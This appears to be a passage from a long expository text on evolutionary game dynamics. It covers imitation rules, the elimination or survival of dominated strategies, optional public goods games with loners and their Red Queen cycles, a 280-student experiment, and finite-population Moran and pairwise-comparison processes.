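The other two classes involve mixtures. A mixture y assigns each strategy k a weight yₖ, and the weights add up to 1. Its payoff and growth rate are the weighted averages Σ yₖπₖ and Σ yₖgₖ. A dynamic is *aggregate-monotonic* if growth rates are in the same order as payoffs for mixtures as well as for single strategies. For any two mixtures y and z,

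Σ yₖgₖ > Σ zₖgₖ exactly when Σ yₖπₖ > Σ zₖπₖ.

Two mixtures with equal payoffs must have equal growth rates, which is possible only if growth rates increase linearly with payoffs. Since the average growth rate is zero, gᵢ = λ(πᵢ − π̄), where λ is positive but may vary with the state of the population. This is the replicator equation with its speed multiplied by λ. In the adjusted replicator equation, for example, λ = 1/(b + π̄).

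A dynamic is *convex-monotonic* if a mixture that earns more than a single strategy also grows faster than it:

if πᵢ < Σ yₖπₖ, then gᵢ < Σ yₖgₖ.

"Imitate the better" fails this condition. In the example with payoffs of 0, 2 and 20, an equal mixture of the lowest-paid and highest-paid strategies earns 10, but it grows at a rate of (−0.45 + 0.80)/2 = 0.175, half the rate of the strategy that earns 2. For rules that use one payoff, the condition holds when h is a straight line or curves upwards.

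A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy, or some mixture of strategies, earns more than it does whatever the rest of the population does, so a rational player would never use it. Hofbauer and Weibull (1996) proved in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies* that every convex-monotonic dynamic eliminates all such strategies if all strategies are present at the start. The elimination continues in rounds, so strategies that become dominated once others have gone also disappear.

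Viossat (2011), in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*, gives a short proof that the frequency xᵢ of a dominated strategy i goes to zero. If the mixture y dominates i, the quantity Σ yₖ ln xₖ − ln xᵢ changes at the rate Σ yₖgₖ − gᵢ. This rate always exceeds some fixed positive number, so the quantity grows without limit. Its first term is never positive, because frequencies are at most 1, so ln xᵢ must fall without limit and xᵢ goes to zero. If a single strategy dominates i, payoff monotonicity is enough for this argument.

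### Contributions decline under any payoff-monotonic rule

In the public goods game with only cooperators and defectors, a defector's expected payoff exceeds a cooperator's by c(1 − r/N), whatever the frequencies of the two strategies. Defection strictly dominates cooperation, so every payoff-monotonic rule, not just the replicator equation or proportional imitation, leads from any mixture to universal defection.

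Letting people choose among several contribution amounts doesn't change this. Each unit still costs the contributor 1 − r/N after their own share comes back, so contributing nothing dominates every positive amount, and the positive contributions all disappear.

The imitation rule does affect how quickly cooperation declines. In the five-player game with r = 3 and c = 1, cooperation takes about 31 units of time to fall from 90% to 10% under proportional imitation at its fastest. Under "imitate the better", every cooperator who observes a defector switches, so dx/dt = −x(1 − x), and the same decline takes 4.4 units. If r rises to 4.5, contributing becomes almost worthwhile, and the decline takes about 163 units under proportional imitation. It still takes 4.4 under "imitate the better", because defectors still earn more. A slow decline in contributions is therefore some evidence about how people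 copy, though simply observing that contributions decline provides almost none.

### When the shape of the rule changes the outcome

With three or more strategies, the best choice may depend on what others are doing, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. If a win pays 3, a tie 2 and a loss 1, the population cycles forever under the replicator equation. The outcome changes if people copy at a rate equal to the natural logarithm of the observed payoff. When nearly everyone plays rock and so earns 2, paper grows at the rate ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.41 and scissors decline at ln 2 − ln 1 = 0.69, whereas both rates are 1 under the replicator equation. Because the losing strategy shrinks faster than the winning one grows, a population that is already close to using a single strategy gets closer to that extreme with every cycle. If the copying rate h curves upwards as payoff increases, the population moves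 away from the extremes.

Rules based on the payoff difference behave differently in this game. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that in zero-sum games with three strategies, every such rule, even "imitate the better", keeps some quantity constant, as the replicator equation does.

A rule under which the copying rate rises less steeply at high payoffs can also preserve a dominated strategy. In a version of Viossat's example, conditions alternate between two equally long seasons. Strategy A pays 9 in the first season and 1 in the second, B pays 1 and then 9, and C always pays 4.5. An equal mixture of A and B earns 5 in both seasons, so it strictly dominates C. But if people copy at a rate equal to the square root of the observed payoff, A and B each have an average rate of (3 + 1)/2 = 2, while C has √4.5, or about 2.12. C therefore grows relative to both A and B over each full cycle and eventually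 takes over.

The seasons in this example come from outside the population, but Hofbauer and Weibull showed that a game can produce such alternation itself. They added a fourth strategy to rock-paper-scissors. Against each of the first three, it earns slightly more than a tie but less than the average of a win, a tie and a loss, so an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors dominates it. If h is not convex, one can choose the payoffs so that the population spends long periods close to all rock, then all paper, then all scissors. During each period most people earn the payoff for a tie, and the fourth strategy survives because it earns slightly more.

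Convexity is thus essentially necessary for rules that depend on one payoff. Rules based on the payoff difference do worse. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, for essentially every nonlinear ψ there is some game in which dominated strategies can survive. Loginov (2019), in *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics*, calls it surprising that "imitate the better" can fail to eliminate them. In all these cases, the dominating alternative is a mixture of strategies. Because the rules are payoff-monotonic, they still eliminate any strategy that a single other strategy always beats.

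Even the replicator equation no longer has this guarantee when generations are separate. Viossat shows that compounding growth then has the same effect as applying a logarithm to payoffs. If the payoffs of A, B and C are numbers of successors, A and B each multiply by 9 over two seasons and C by 4.5² = 20.25, before dividing by total population growth. If a baseline of 100 successors is added to each payoff, A and B each multiply by 11,009 and C by about 10,920, so C's share of the population declines.

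### Observing several people

So far, each person has observed one other. Schlag (1996), in *Which one should I imitate?*, lets people see two. The rule he selects is a form of proportional imitation in which a person is more likely to copy one of the two if the other earned little. When everyone uses it, strategy i grows per round at the rate

[1 + (M − π̄)/(M − m)] × (πᵢ − π̄)/(M − m),

where m and M are the lowest and highest possible payoffs. The term in square brackets is the gain in speed from the second observation. It falls from 2 to 1 as the average payoff rises from m to M. The dynamic is aggregate-monotonic, so for a single population it is the replicator equation at a varying speed.

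The search rule that Sandholm describes extends the pattern to larger samples if the number of draws is limited. Scale payoffs so that they run from 0 to 1, and let a person look at up to k others in turn. The person copies each with a probability equal to that person's payoff, and stops after the first switch. The chance of passing over a randomly drawn person is 1 − π̄. The searcher therefore ends up copying a user of i with probability xᵢπᵢS, where

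S = 1 + (1 − π̄) + … + (1 − π̄)ᵏ⁻¹ = [1 − (1 − π̄)ᵏ]/π̄,

and keeps the old strategy with probability (1 − π̄)ᵏ. Putting these together, xᵢ changes by Sxᵢ(πᵢ − π̄) per round. With k = 1 this is the replicator equation in discrete steps, and with k = 2 it is Schlag's result. As k grows, S approaches 1/π̄, which gives Maynard Smith's adjusted equation.

Hofbauer and Schlag (2000), in *Sophisticated imitation in cyclic games*, studied larger samples in games between two populations. One of their examples is Matching Pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. As the sample grows without limit, their dynamic becomes Maynard Smith's version for two populations, which Hofbauer and Sigmund give as

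dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ/π̄ − 1)

for each population, with its own average payoff.

The additional observations matter because they make each population change more slowly when it is doing well. In continuous time, sampling two or more people is enough to stabilise the equilibrium of such cyclic games, whereas play would circle endlessly under the replicator equation. When people revise in discrete rounds, they overshoot, and the equilibrium is unstable. Hofbauer and Schlag found a rule that still keeps play in a close cycle around the equilibrium if people observe more than one other person.

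The public goods game has only one population, so larger samples change only how fast cooperation falls. In the five-player example, treated in continuous time, cooperation takes about 31 time units to fall from 90% to 10% with one observation, 21 with two, and 15 in the limit of very many observations.

### Rules that favour rare or common strategies

In all these models, people come across each strategy in proportion to how many use it. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, showed that this matters by studying dynamics in which people sometimes adopt a strategy that nobody around them uses. They proved that for every dynamic meeting four conditions, there is a game in which a strategy survives even though one other strategy always earns more. The conditions are that the dynamic varies smoothly with payoffs and frequencies, growth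 rates correlate positively with payoffs, the population rests only at Nash equilibria, and an unused strategy enters if it is a best response.

The proof uses a three-strategy game, the hypnodisk game, whose nonlinear payoffs make the population cycle from almost any starting point under every such dynamic. Hofbauer and Sandholm then add a fourth strategy, a slightly inferior copy of one of the three. They first try this method on bad rock-paper-scissors, in which the population also keeps cycling, for two families of dynamics in which people choose candidates from a list of all strategies. In that game, they add a twin of scissors with exactly the same payoffs. Scissors and the twin attract equal numbers of new users, so the rarer one gains more relative to its size and their shares even out. Hofbauer and Sandholm then lower the twin's payoff slightly. Scissors now dominates the twin, but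 the advantage of being rare makes up for the difference, and the twin's share keeps returning to more than a sixth of the population. The general theorem does not cover pure imitation, but it covers people who almost always imitate and occasionally choose a strategy directly.

Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, showed that pure imitation can have the same effect. Under their rules, a person first picks a candidate strategy from those used by the people they meet, then decides whether to adopt it on the basis of payoffs. If the person meets at least three people, lists the strategies they use and picks one from the list at random, rare strategies are picked more often than their share of the population warrants. If the person instead picks the strategy that most of them use, common strategies are picked disproportionately often.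 Neither rule is payoff-monotonic, even when the second step responds to payoffs in the usual way.

In one of their rules, people who meet someone with their own strategy try again, up to m times in total, because they already know how that strategy works. If they find a different strategy, they adopt it with a probability proportional to its payoff. Suppose one strategy always pays u₁ and another always pays less, u₂. When the worse strategy is rare, its users usually meet someone different on the first try, while users of the better one usually use all m tries. The worse strategy then grows if m·u₂ > u₁. With m = 2 and u₂ 20% below u₁, the worse strategy settles at a third of the population.

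The same rule can sustain cooperation in the five-player public goods game. Let m = 2, and let the probability of adopting a strategy be proportional to 1 plus its payoff. A defector finds a cooperator within two attempts with probability x(2 − x), and a cooperator finds a defector with probability (1 − x)(1 + x). More people switch to cooperation than away from it if

(2 − x)(0.6 + 2.4x) > (1 + x)(1 + 2.4x).

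This holds until x reaches about 0.30, so cooperation settles at 30% from any mixture.

Following the majority can instead preserve cooperation. Suppose each person meets three others, considers the strategy that most of them use, and adopts it with the same probability as before. Cooperation then takes over if it starts above about 59% and dies out if it starts below. A lone defector in a cooperative population is almost never part of a majority, so hardly anyone copies the defector's strategy despite its higher payoff. Mertikopoulos and Viossat point out that conformist bias can preserve cooperation in earlier models of the Prisoner's Dilemma, including those of Boyd and Richerson.

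Cooperation survives in both examples only because defectors sometimes adopt a strategy with a lower payoff than their own. If people compare payoffs and never switch to a lower one, cooperators can become defectors but never the reverse, and cooperation dies out however people choose which strategies to compare with their own. Dominated strategies can still survive such comparisons if payoffs keep changing. Mertikopoulos and Viossat simulated an environment that switched regularly between favouring one strategy and favouring another, with a payoff of 1 for the favoured strategy and 0 for the other. A third strategy, whose payoff was always 0.05 lower than that of one of these two, made up about 20% of the population on average, and about 10% when the difference was 0.1. Whenever the environment favoured the two similar strategies, people using the remaining one copied both, which replaced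 the users that the inferior strategy kept losing to the slightly better one. Cooperation can't survive this way when the only strategies are cooperation and defection, because there is no third group whose members could switch to cooperating.

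## Public goods games that people can decline to join, 2001 to 2003

A third group of this kind exists when people can decline to play. In a 1755 essay, the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau described hunters who need each other to catch a stag, although any of them could catch a hare alone. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001) gave the players of a public goods game the same option of acting alone in *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games*. Christoph Hauert, Silvia De Monte, Josef Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund published this analysis a year later as *Replicator dynamics for optional public good games* (2002). They made the wider case for voluntary participation in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (2002). The option of staying out can sustain cooperation even when everyone is anonymous, whereas punishment and reward can do so only if players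 know who defected.

### A game with loners

From time to time, N people from a large, well-mixed population receive an invitation to play. Cooperators and defectors accept, while loners refuse and earn a fixed income σ. If S people accept, they play an ordinary public goods game and divide the pool among S people instead of N. If only one person accepts, that person also earns σ. The contribution c is 1, and σ lies between 0 and r − 1, so a loner does better than a member of a group of defectors but worse than a member of a group of cooperators. People choose a strategy before they know who else was invited, and they cannot react to the group they end up in.

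Hauert and colleagues assume that the three frequencies change through proportional imitation, which leads to the replicator equation. They cite Weibull, Schlag, and Hofbauer and Sigmund for this approach.

### The three expected payoffs

Let x, y and z be the frequencies of cooperators, defectors and loners, and let f = x/(x + y) be the cooperators' share of those willing to play. A defector who accepts an invitation finds no other participant with probability zᴺ⁻¹ and then earns σ. In a group of S, the defector's S − 1 co-players include f(S − 1) cooperators on average, which makes the expected payoff rf(S − 1)/S. Averaging this over all group sizes requires the mean of 1/S, which is (1 − zᴺ)/[N(1 − z)]. The expected payoffs are therefore

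π_L = σ

π_D = σzᴺ⁻¹ + rf{1 − (1 − zᴺ)/[N(1 − z)]}

π_C = π_D − F(z).

F(z) is what a person loses on average by cooperating instead of defecting. In a group of S, the net cost of cooperating is 1 − r/S. Averaging this cost over all groups of two or more gives

F(z) = 1 + (r − 1)zᴺ⁻¹ − (r/N)(1 − zᴺ)/(1 − z).

The loss F depends on how many people stay out, but not on how many of the participants cooperate or on what loners earn. When nobody stays out, F is 1 − r/N, as in the compulsory game. When most people stay out, the few groups that form are small. If r is greater than 2, a contributor in a group of two gets back more than they put in, and F becomes negative. Defection then no longer dominates cooperation, so the theorems about the elimination of dominated strategies don't apply.

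### How cooperators can earn more

Within any group, a defector still earns exactly 1 more than a cooperator, but cooperators can earn more on average across many groups. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Hauert and colleagues give an example with two groups of ten and r = 5. In a group with eight cooperators and two defectors, the cooperators earn 3 dollars each and the defectors 4. In a group with two cooperators and eight defectors, the cooperators earn nothing and the defectors earn 1 dollar each. Defectors earn a dollar more than cooperators in both groups, but across the two groups cooperators average 2.40 dollars and defectors 1.60, because most of the cooperators are in the group with higher earnings.

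The example relies on a very uneven split. If groups of ten formed at random, a defector would expect to earn 0.50 dollars more than a cooperator. In small groups, random grouping is enough to give cooperators the higher average payoff, because a cooperator's group always contains at least one contributor. Suppose r = 3, people meet in random pairs, and half of them cooperate. Two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing, while in a mixed pair the cooperator earns 0.5 and the defector 1.5. Cooperators then average 1.25 and defectors 0.75.

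The three strategies therefore beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. With N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, a lone defector in a group of cooperators earns 2.4, while cooperators in a group without defectors earn 2, so defection spreads. Once nearly everyone defects, participants earn about 0 and loners earn 1, so people drop out. After most have dropped out, groups are small and cooperators earn more than defectors.

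### Two variables and a closed orbit

Since the three frequencies add up to 1, two variables are enough to describe the population. Hauert and colleagues chose f and z, for which the replicator equation becomes

df/dt = −f(1 − f)F(z)

dz/dt = z(1 − z)(1 − zᴺ⁻¹)[σ − (r − 1)f].

The equation for f is the two-strategy replicator equation for cooperators and defectors. The equation for z compares loners with participants as a whole. Each unit contributed to the pool adds r − 1 to the group's total earnings, so participants who are joined by at least one other participant earn (r − 1)f on average. Loners become more common when that average is below σ.

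Whether f rises or falls thus depends only on z, and whether z rises or falls depends only on f. Suppose that nearly everyone takes part and most participants cooperate. Groups are large, so f falls. When it drops below σ/(r − 1), people begin to leave. Once the loners' share passes ẑ, where F is zero, groups are small enough for f to rise again. When f exceeds σ/(r − 1), people return, groups grow, and cooperation starts to decline.

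This reasoning shows that the population circles, but it could still spiral inwards or outwards. To rule that out, divide both equations by the positive quantity f(1 − f)z(1 − z)(1 − zᴺ⁻¹). This changes how fast the population moves but not the path it takes. The result is

df/dt = −g(z), with g(z) = F(z)/[z(1 − z)(1 − zᴺ⁻¹)]

dz/dt = l(f), with l(f) = [σ − (r − 1)f]/[f(1 − f)].

Now let G(z) and L(f) be functions whose derivatives are g and l. Their sum H = G(z) + L(f) changes at the rate g(z)l(f) − l(f)g(z), which is zero, so H stays constant. L has a single peak at f = σ/(r − 1), and when r is greater than 2, G has a single peak at ẑ. Both fall without limit towards the ends of their ranges. If H is pictured as height, it forms a single hill, and the population moves around the summit along one of the hill's contour lines, all of which are closed loops.

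When r is 2 or less, a player's own contribution returns no more to that player than they put in, even in a group of two. F is then positive for every z below 1, so f always falls and everyone ends up a loner. A few cooperators who appear by chance can still briefly raise participation before everyone becomes a loner again.

### Five players, r = 3 and a loner's income of 1

In the five-player example with σ = 1, cooperators make up σ/(r − 1) = 1/2 of the participants at the rest point. The loners' share follows from

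F(z) = 0.4 − 0.6z − 0.6z² − 0.6z³ + 1.4z⁴ = 0,

which has the solution z = 0.461. Half of the remaining 53.9% cooperate and half defect, so the population consists of about 27% cooperators, 27% defectors and 46% loners. The cost of cooperating in each possible group shows why cooperators and defectors earn the same there.

| Participants, including oneself | Return on a unit paid in | Net cost of cooperating | Chance of such a group at the rest point |
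|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no game | 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 21% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 37% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 29% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 8% |

The gain from cooperating in groups of two exactly offsets the losses in groups of four and five.

A population that starts elsewhere never reaches this mixture. It cycles around it, and the starting point permanently sets the size of the cycle because the equation neither damps nor amplifies the oscillation. Near the rest point, one cycle takes about 18 time units, or about 51 comparisons per person at the fastest possible rate of proportional imitation. On a wider orbit, where f swings between 25% and 75%, the loners' share ranges from 14% to 80%. If f swings between 10% and 90%, the loners' share ranges from 2% to 96%.

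### Why nobody gains in the long run

The logarithm of z changes at the rate σ − π̄. Since z returns to its starting value after a full cycle, these changes sum to zero, and the population's average payoff over the cycle is exactly σ. The same argument for x and y shows that cooperators and defectors also average σ. People keep changing their strategies, but over time they earn what they would have earned without the public good. Hauert and colleagues therefore named the mechanism after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in whose country one has to run to stay in the same place.

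A more productive public good therefore doesn't raise anyone's payoff, and most of the players it draws in are defectors. For N = 5 and σ = 1, the rest point moves as follows.

| r | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 23% | 11% | 66% |
| 3 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| 3.5 | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| 4 | 27% | 53% | 20% |
| 4.5 | 26% | 64% | 10% |

Raising r from 3 to 4 leaves the share of cooperators almost unchanged but doubles the share of defectors. By contrast, raising the loner's income σ from 1 to 1.5 at r = 3 leaves the number of loners the same, lifts cooperators to 40% of the population, lowers defectors to 13%, and raises everyone's long-run income to 1.5. Larger groups lead to more loners without changing the ratio of cooperators to defectors.

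### Other ways of changing strategy

Hauert and colleagues warn that this model is highly degenerate. It has an exactly conserved quantity and a continuous family of closed loops, and a small change to the model would normally destroy both. They therefore tried other ways for players to change strategy.

If people always copy someone who earns more, the cycles need not keep their initial size. In *The Dynamics of Public Goods*, Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund (2004) show that closed orbits remain for N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, but that for other values the population can spiral towards or away from the rest point. In simulations of 5,000 people, Hauert and colleagues found that always copying a higher earner produced stable oscillations. These persisted when people sometimes switched at random or copied someone who earned less, and when σ, r and N varied randomly. However, Hauert (2003) notes in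 the online tutorial *Volunteering in Public Goods games* that under the replicator equation, the randomness of a finite population pushes the population outwards until one strategy takes over.

Under a best-reply rule, people who reconsider their strategy know the composition of the population and choose whatever earns most at that moment, rather than copying others. The oscillations then die down, and the population settles at the rest point. A population that starts with nearly all defectors first becomes all loners and stays that way until a few cooperators appear by chance.

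Hauert and colleagues also placed players on a square lattice of 50 by 50 sites, where they played only with their neighbours and copied only them, by proportional imitation. When everyone had to play, cooperators survived only if r was at least about 3.9, by forming clusters that limited their contact with defectors. With σ = 1 and the option to stay out, they survived for every r above 2. Waves of cooperators, defectors and loners travelled across the lattice, and loners died out only when r exceeded about 4.17. According to *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games* (2003), the option to stay out lowers the threshold for lasting cooperation even more in larger groups. The result that everyone averages σ does not hold on the lattice. When r was low, the average payoff was below σ, so the players would have been better off without a public good.

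Later studies have continued to find that the order of the cycle is more robust than its size. Stock, Valverde and colleagues (2024), in *Interplay of Reward and Size of Groups in the Optional Public Goods Game*, simulated 10,000 people who followed the Fermi rule, under which the chance of copying rises along an S-shaped curve with the payoff difference. With groups of five, σ = 1 and little noise in copying, the three strategies coexisted with small fluctuations at r = 2.5 and went through large cycles at r = 3.5. Bousseyroux, Zérah and Benzaquen (2025), in *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation*, returned to proportional imitation but divided the population into two groups whose members play together and copy only within their own group. The cycles then often die down, provided neither group starts with too many people using the same strategy. When the cycles die down, the overall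 shares of cooperators and loners settle at the rest point of the undivided population, so dividing the population stabilizes the level of cooperation but does not raise it.

Hauert and colleagues called their results extremely robust. The survival of cooperation is robust because it follows from the ranking of the three payoffs, and the location of the rest point is also robust in well-mixed populations. Whether a population keeps cycling, however, depends on how people change their strategies.

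### An experiment with 280 students

Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski tested the predicted cycle on people in *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game* (2003). Semmann's doctoral thesis, *Human Cooperative Behavior* (2003), gives the details. In the experiment, 280 first-semester biology students in Bonn, Hamburg and Kiel played in 20 groups of 14. Each student started with 10 euros, sat between partitions and chose by pressing silent buttons.

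In every round, a computer picked six of the 14 students. Each of the six either took a fixed 1.25 euros or joined the game, and those who joined then decided whether to pay 1.25 euros into the pool, without knowing how many others had joined. The computer multiplied the pool by 3.6 and divided it among those who had joined. A screen showed all 14 students how many had chosen each strategy and what they had earned. The game lasted 57 rounds, though the students didn't know this in advance. To imitate a larger population, the experimenters told them that some of the "players" would be recorded strategies from earlier sessions.

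The experimenters faked the results shown on the screen during the first seven rounds so that they could test each step of the cycle separately. The screen showed an average of 79% loners in six groups, 61% cooperators in eight, and 64% defectors in the other six. In round eight, the students' choices followed the prediction in all three cases. Defection was the most common choice in groups shown mostly cooperators, staying out in groups shown mostly defectors, and cooperation in groups shown mostly loners (p < 0.004 across the 20 groups).

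From then on the screen showed real choices. Whenever the most common strategy changed from one round to the next, Semmann checked whether the new one was the predicted successor. The predicted changes were significantly more frequent than changes in the opposite direction (p < 0.001). To make the cycles visible, he also lined up the groups at the round in which a given strategy first peaked, and averaged the ten rounds from there. That strategy was bound to decline afterwards because the starting point was its peak. The order in which the others replaced it is better evidence, and it matched the prediction.

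The average frequencies were close to the theoretical values but differed from them significantly. With N = 6, r = 3.6 and a loner's income equal to the contribution, the rest point has 42% loners, and cooperators make up 38% of the participants. The students stayed out 33% of the time, and 43% of those who joined cooperated. Cooperation made up 30% of all choices in rounds 21 to 35 and 29% in rounds 36 to 50, without the usual collapse. Players in all 20 groups could stay out, however, so the conclusion that this option sustained cooperation rests on a comparison with compulsory games in other experiments.

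Loners earned 1.25 euros per round, while cooperators averaged 1.32 and defectors 1.46. The formula for F(z) gives the same 14-cent gap between defectors and cooperators when 33% of players stay out. The model described the payoffs well, even though the students joined more often than it predicts.

### Copying or best reply

Semmann and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether the cycle occurs, and it gives only indirect evidence about what drives it. Two of the three steps in round eight fit copying and best reply equally well. If the screen shows four cooperators, a defector and a loner, the defector has earned the most, and defecting is also the best reply. If it shows four defectors, a cooperator and a loner, a player following either rule would stay out.

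The step from loners to cooperators is harder to explain by copying. Suppose the screen shows four loners, one cooperator and one defector. The defector has earned 2.25 euros, each loner 1.25 and the cooperator 1.00, so a student who copies the highest earner will defect. Cooperators can do better than defectors only in a comparison across several groups, and the screen showed one group at a time. Students who switched to cooperating may still have been copying, if they remembered earlier rounds or saw a group made up entirely of cooperators. Or they may have worked out that a contribution to a small group pays for itself, which involves no copying.

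The speed of the cycles is evidence against proportional imitation in particular. With this experiment's payoffs, even the fastest form of that rule takes about 49 comparisons per person to complete one cycle near the rest point. The students' choices completed a full cycle within ten rounds, during which the average student made about four decisions. People who always copy a better earner or choose best replies could move that fast.

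The payoffs also conflict with the replicator equation. Under the equation, the ratio of defectors to loners grows as long as defectors earn more. In the experiment, defectors earned on average 21 cents more per round than loners, yet the ratio barely changed from rounds 21–35 to rounds 36–50. Very slow copying could explain the stable ratio, but it could not explain the rapid cycles.

Some students apparently looked further ahead than either rule assumes. *Aussteiger fördern die Kooperation* (Seefeldt, 2003), an article in the German online magazine *Telepolis*, reported that groups occasionally skipped a step of the cycle. The researchers attributed this to players who had seen through the pattern and tried to play against it. For example, a student who expects others to switch to defection might stay out one round early. The researchers said that skipping a step gave these players no advantage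 and that the usual order gradually returned.

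## Reproduction and copying in finite populations and networks, 2005 to 2024

The replicator equation treats a population as infinitely large. The students in Semmann's experiment played in groups of 14, where one person's change of strategy moves a frequency by about seven percentage points. A model of such a group has to follow individuals who change one at a time, partly by chance. In 2005, Traulsen and colleagues worked out what two such models become as the population grows. The model of copying leads to the standard replicator equation, and the model of reproduction leads to Maynard Smith's adjusted version. In small populations and on networks, processes that lead to the same equation can have different outcomes.

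### Two processes for a finite population

A well-mixed population has M individuals, of whom i use strategy A and the rest use B. Everyone interacts with a representative sample of the others, so all users of a strategy have the same expected payoff. At each step, at most one individual changes.

The model of reproduction is the Moran process, named after the statistician Patrick Moran. One individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. Moran gave each type a fixed fitness, and researchers first applied the process to games in 2004. In their version, fitness is 1 − w + wπ, where π is the payoff and w is the strength of selection. At w = 0 the game has no effect on reproduction, and at w = 1 fitness equals the payoff.

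The number of A users rises by one when an A user reproduces and the offspring replaces a B user. This happens with probability

T⁺ = (i/M) × (M − i)/M × (1 − w + wπ_A)/(1 − w + wπ̄).

The probability T⁻ that the number falls by one is the same expression with π_B in place of π_A in the numerator.

Traulsen and colleagues objected that this kind of selection requires perfect information about the whole population, because every individual's chances depend on average fitness. They proposed a pairwise comparison that uses only local information. A random individual looks at another random individual and takes over the other's strategy with probability

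p = 1/2 + (w/2) × (other's payoff − own payoff)/Δ,

where Δ is the largest possible payoff difference. The transition probabilities are then

T⁺ = (i/M) × (M − i)/M × [1/2 + (w/2)(π_A − π_B)/Δ]

T⁻ = (i/M) × (M − i)/M × [1/2 − (w/2)(π_A − π_B)/Δ].

This rule is a case of Helbing's general form, with equal weight on the two payoffs. When two people have equal payoffs, one who looks at the other switches with probability 0.5. In the five-player public goods game with r = 3 and c = 1, Δ is 2.8 and defectors expect to earn 0.4 more than cooperators. At w = 1, a cooperator who looks at a defector switches with probability 0.57, and a defector who looks at a cooperator switches with probability 0.43. Under proportional imitation at its fastest, these probabilities are 0.14 and 0. Under both rules, the cooperator's probability of switching is higher than the defector's by 1/7.

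### Drift, noise and the infinite limit

Let one unit of time contain M steps, so that each individual gets one turn on average. Each change moves the frequency x = i/M by 1/M. Over a unit of time, x therefore changes on average by

a(x) = T⁺ − T⁻.

The random parts of successive steps are independent, so their variances add up. Over a unit of time they give a variance of about

b²(x) = (T⁺ + T⁻)/M.

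For large M, the frequency then follows

dx/dt = a(x) + b(x)ξ,

where ξ stands for random noise of unit strength. Physicists call a(x) the drift. Biologists use the same word for the noise, which Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, acknowledge can be a source of confusion.

Under pairwise comparison, T⁺ and T⁻ always add up to x(1 − x), so b is the square root of x(1 − x)/M. When half the population uses each strategy, noise shifts the frequency by about 5 percentage points per unit of time in a population of 100, and by about half a percentage point in a population of 10,000. The noise is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, so a strategy that has died out stays extinct.

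As M grows, b shrinks to zero and only a(x) is left. For the copying model this gives

dx/dt = (w/Δ) x(π_A − π̄),

the standard replicator equation at a constant speed. For the Moran process it gives

dx/dt = x(π_A − π̄)/(Γ + π̄), with Γ = (1 − w)/w,

which is the adjusted equation with Γ as the baseline. Average fitness appears in this equation because individuals in the Moran process compete for a share of all births, and a given payoff advantage secures a smaller extra share when everyone is doing well. Two people who compare payoffs respond to the difference between them, whatever the rest of the population earns.

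The result concerns only these two processes, since each equation has both a biological and a cultural derivation.

### What the simulations showed

Traulsen and colleagues simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma in which helping lowers the helper's payoff by 0.5 and raises the other player's by 1. They set w to 0.9, started with 10% defectors in a population of 200, and averaged the results of a million runs. The simulations closely followed the two limiting equations. Defection spread much faster under the Moran process: according to the equations, defectors reach half the population after about 4.3 units of time, compared with 7.3 under pairwise comparison.

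The researchers then varied the population size M. When the equation gives 50% defectors, they measured how far the simulated average was from 50% and the variance between runs. Both shrank in proportion to 1/M. The typical distance of a single run from the average is the square root of the variance, so halving that distance requires a population four times as large.

Their other example was Dawkins's courtship game, in which the frequencies in two populations circle a balanced mixture under the standard equation and spiral into it under the adjusted one. In the simulations with pairwise comparison, the frequencies spiralled outwards on average at every population size. This outward movement was proportional to 1/M, where M is the population size, so the closed loops exist only in an infinite population.

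Under the Moran process, the outcome depends on population size. Selection pulls the frequencies towards the balanced mixture, while noise pushes them away from it. Above a critical population size, selection outweighs noise and the mixture is stable. Below that size, noise outweighs selection and the frequencies move in the opposite direction to that in the infinite-population limit. The critical size falls as selection becomes stronger.

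### A lone defector among 99 cooperators

Without mutation, a finite population eventually reaches a state in which everyone uses the same strategy. Biologists call the takeover fixation. To find its probability, let φᵢ be the chance that A takes over when it starts with i users. After one step the population has one A user more, one fewer or the same number, so

φᵢ = T⁺φᵢ₊₁ + T⁻φᵢ₋₁ + (1 − T⁺ − T⁻)φᵢ.

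Rearranging gives

φᵢ₊₁ − φᵢ = γᵢ(φᵢ − φᵢ₋₁), with γᵢ = T⁻/T⁺.

Each additional A user thus raises the chance of takeover by γᵢ times as much as the one before. If γ is the same for every i, the increments form a geometric series. They must add up to 1, since φ₀ = 0 and φ_M = 1, and therefore

φᵢ = (1 − γⁱ)/(1 − γᴹ).

If the payoffs have no effect, γ is 1 and φᵢ is i/M. A single individual then takes over with probability 1/M.

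In the linear public goods game, γ is constant because defectors always have the same payoff advantage. If δ is that advantage multiplied by w/Δ, a cooperator who compares payoffs with a defector switches with probability (1 + δ)/2, and a defector who compares payoffs with a cooperator switches with probability (1 − δ)/2. For defectors, γ is therefore (1 − δ)/(1 + δ). With five players, r = 3 and a population of 100, δ is 0.1 when w is about 0.66, which makes γ about 0.82.

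| Defectors at the start, out of 100 | Chance that defection takes over | The same under pure chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 1% |
| 5 | 63% | 5% |
| 10 | 87% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.996% | 50% |

A lone defector takes over with a probability of about 0.18, although the replicator equation predicts that defection spreads from any starting frequency above zero. With probability 0.45, the first change in the number of defectors is from one to zero, and defection dies out. A lone cooperator among 99 defectors takes over with a probability of about 4 in 10 billion.

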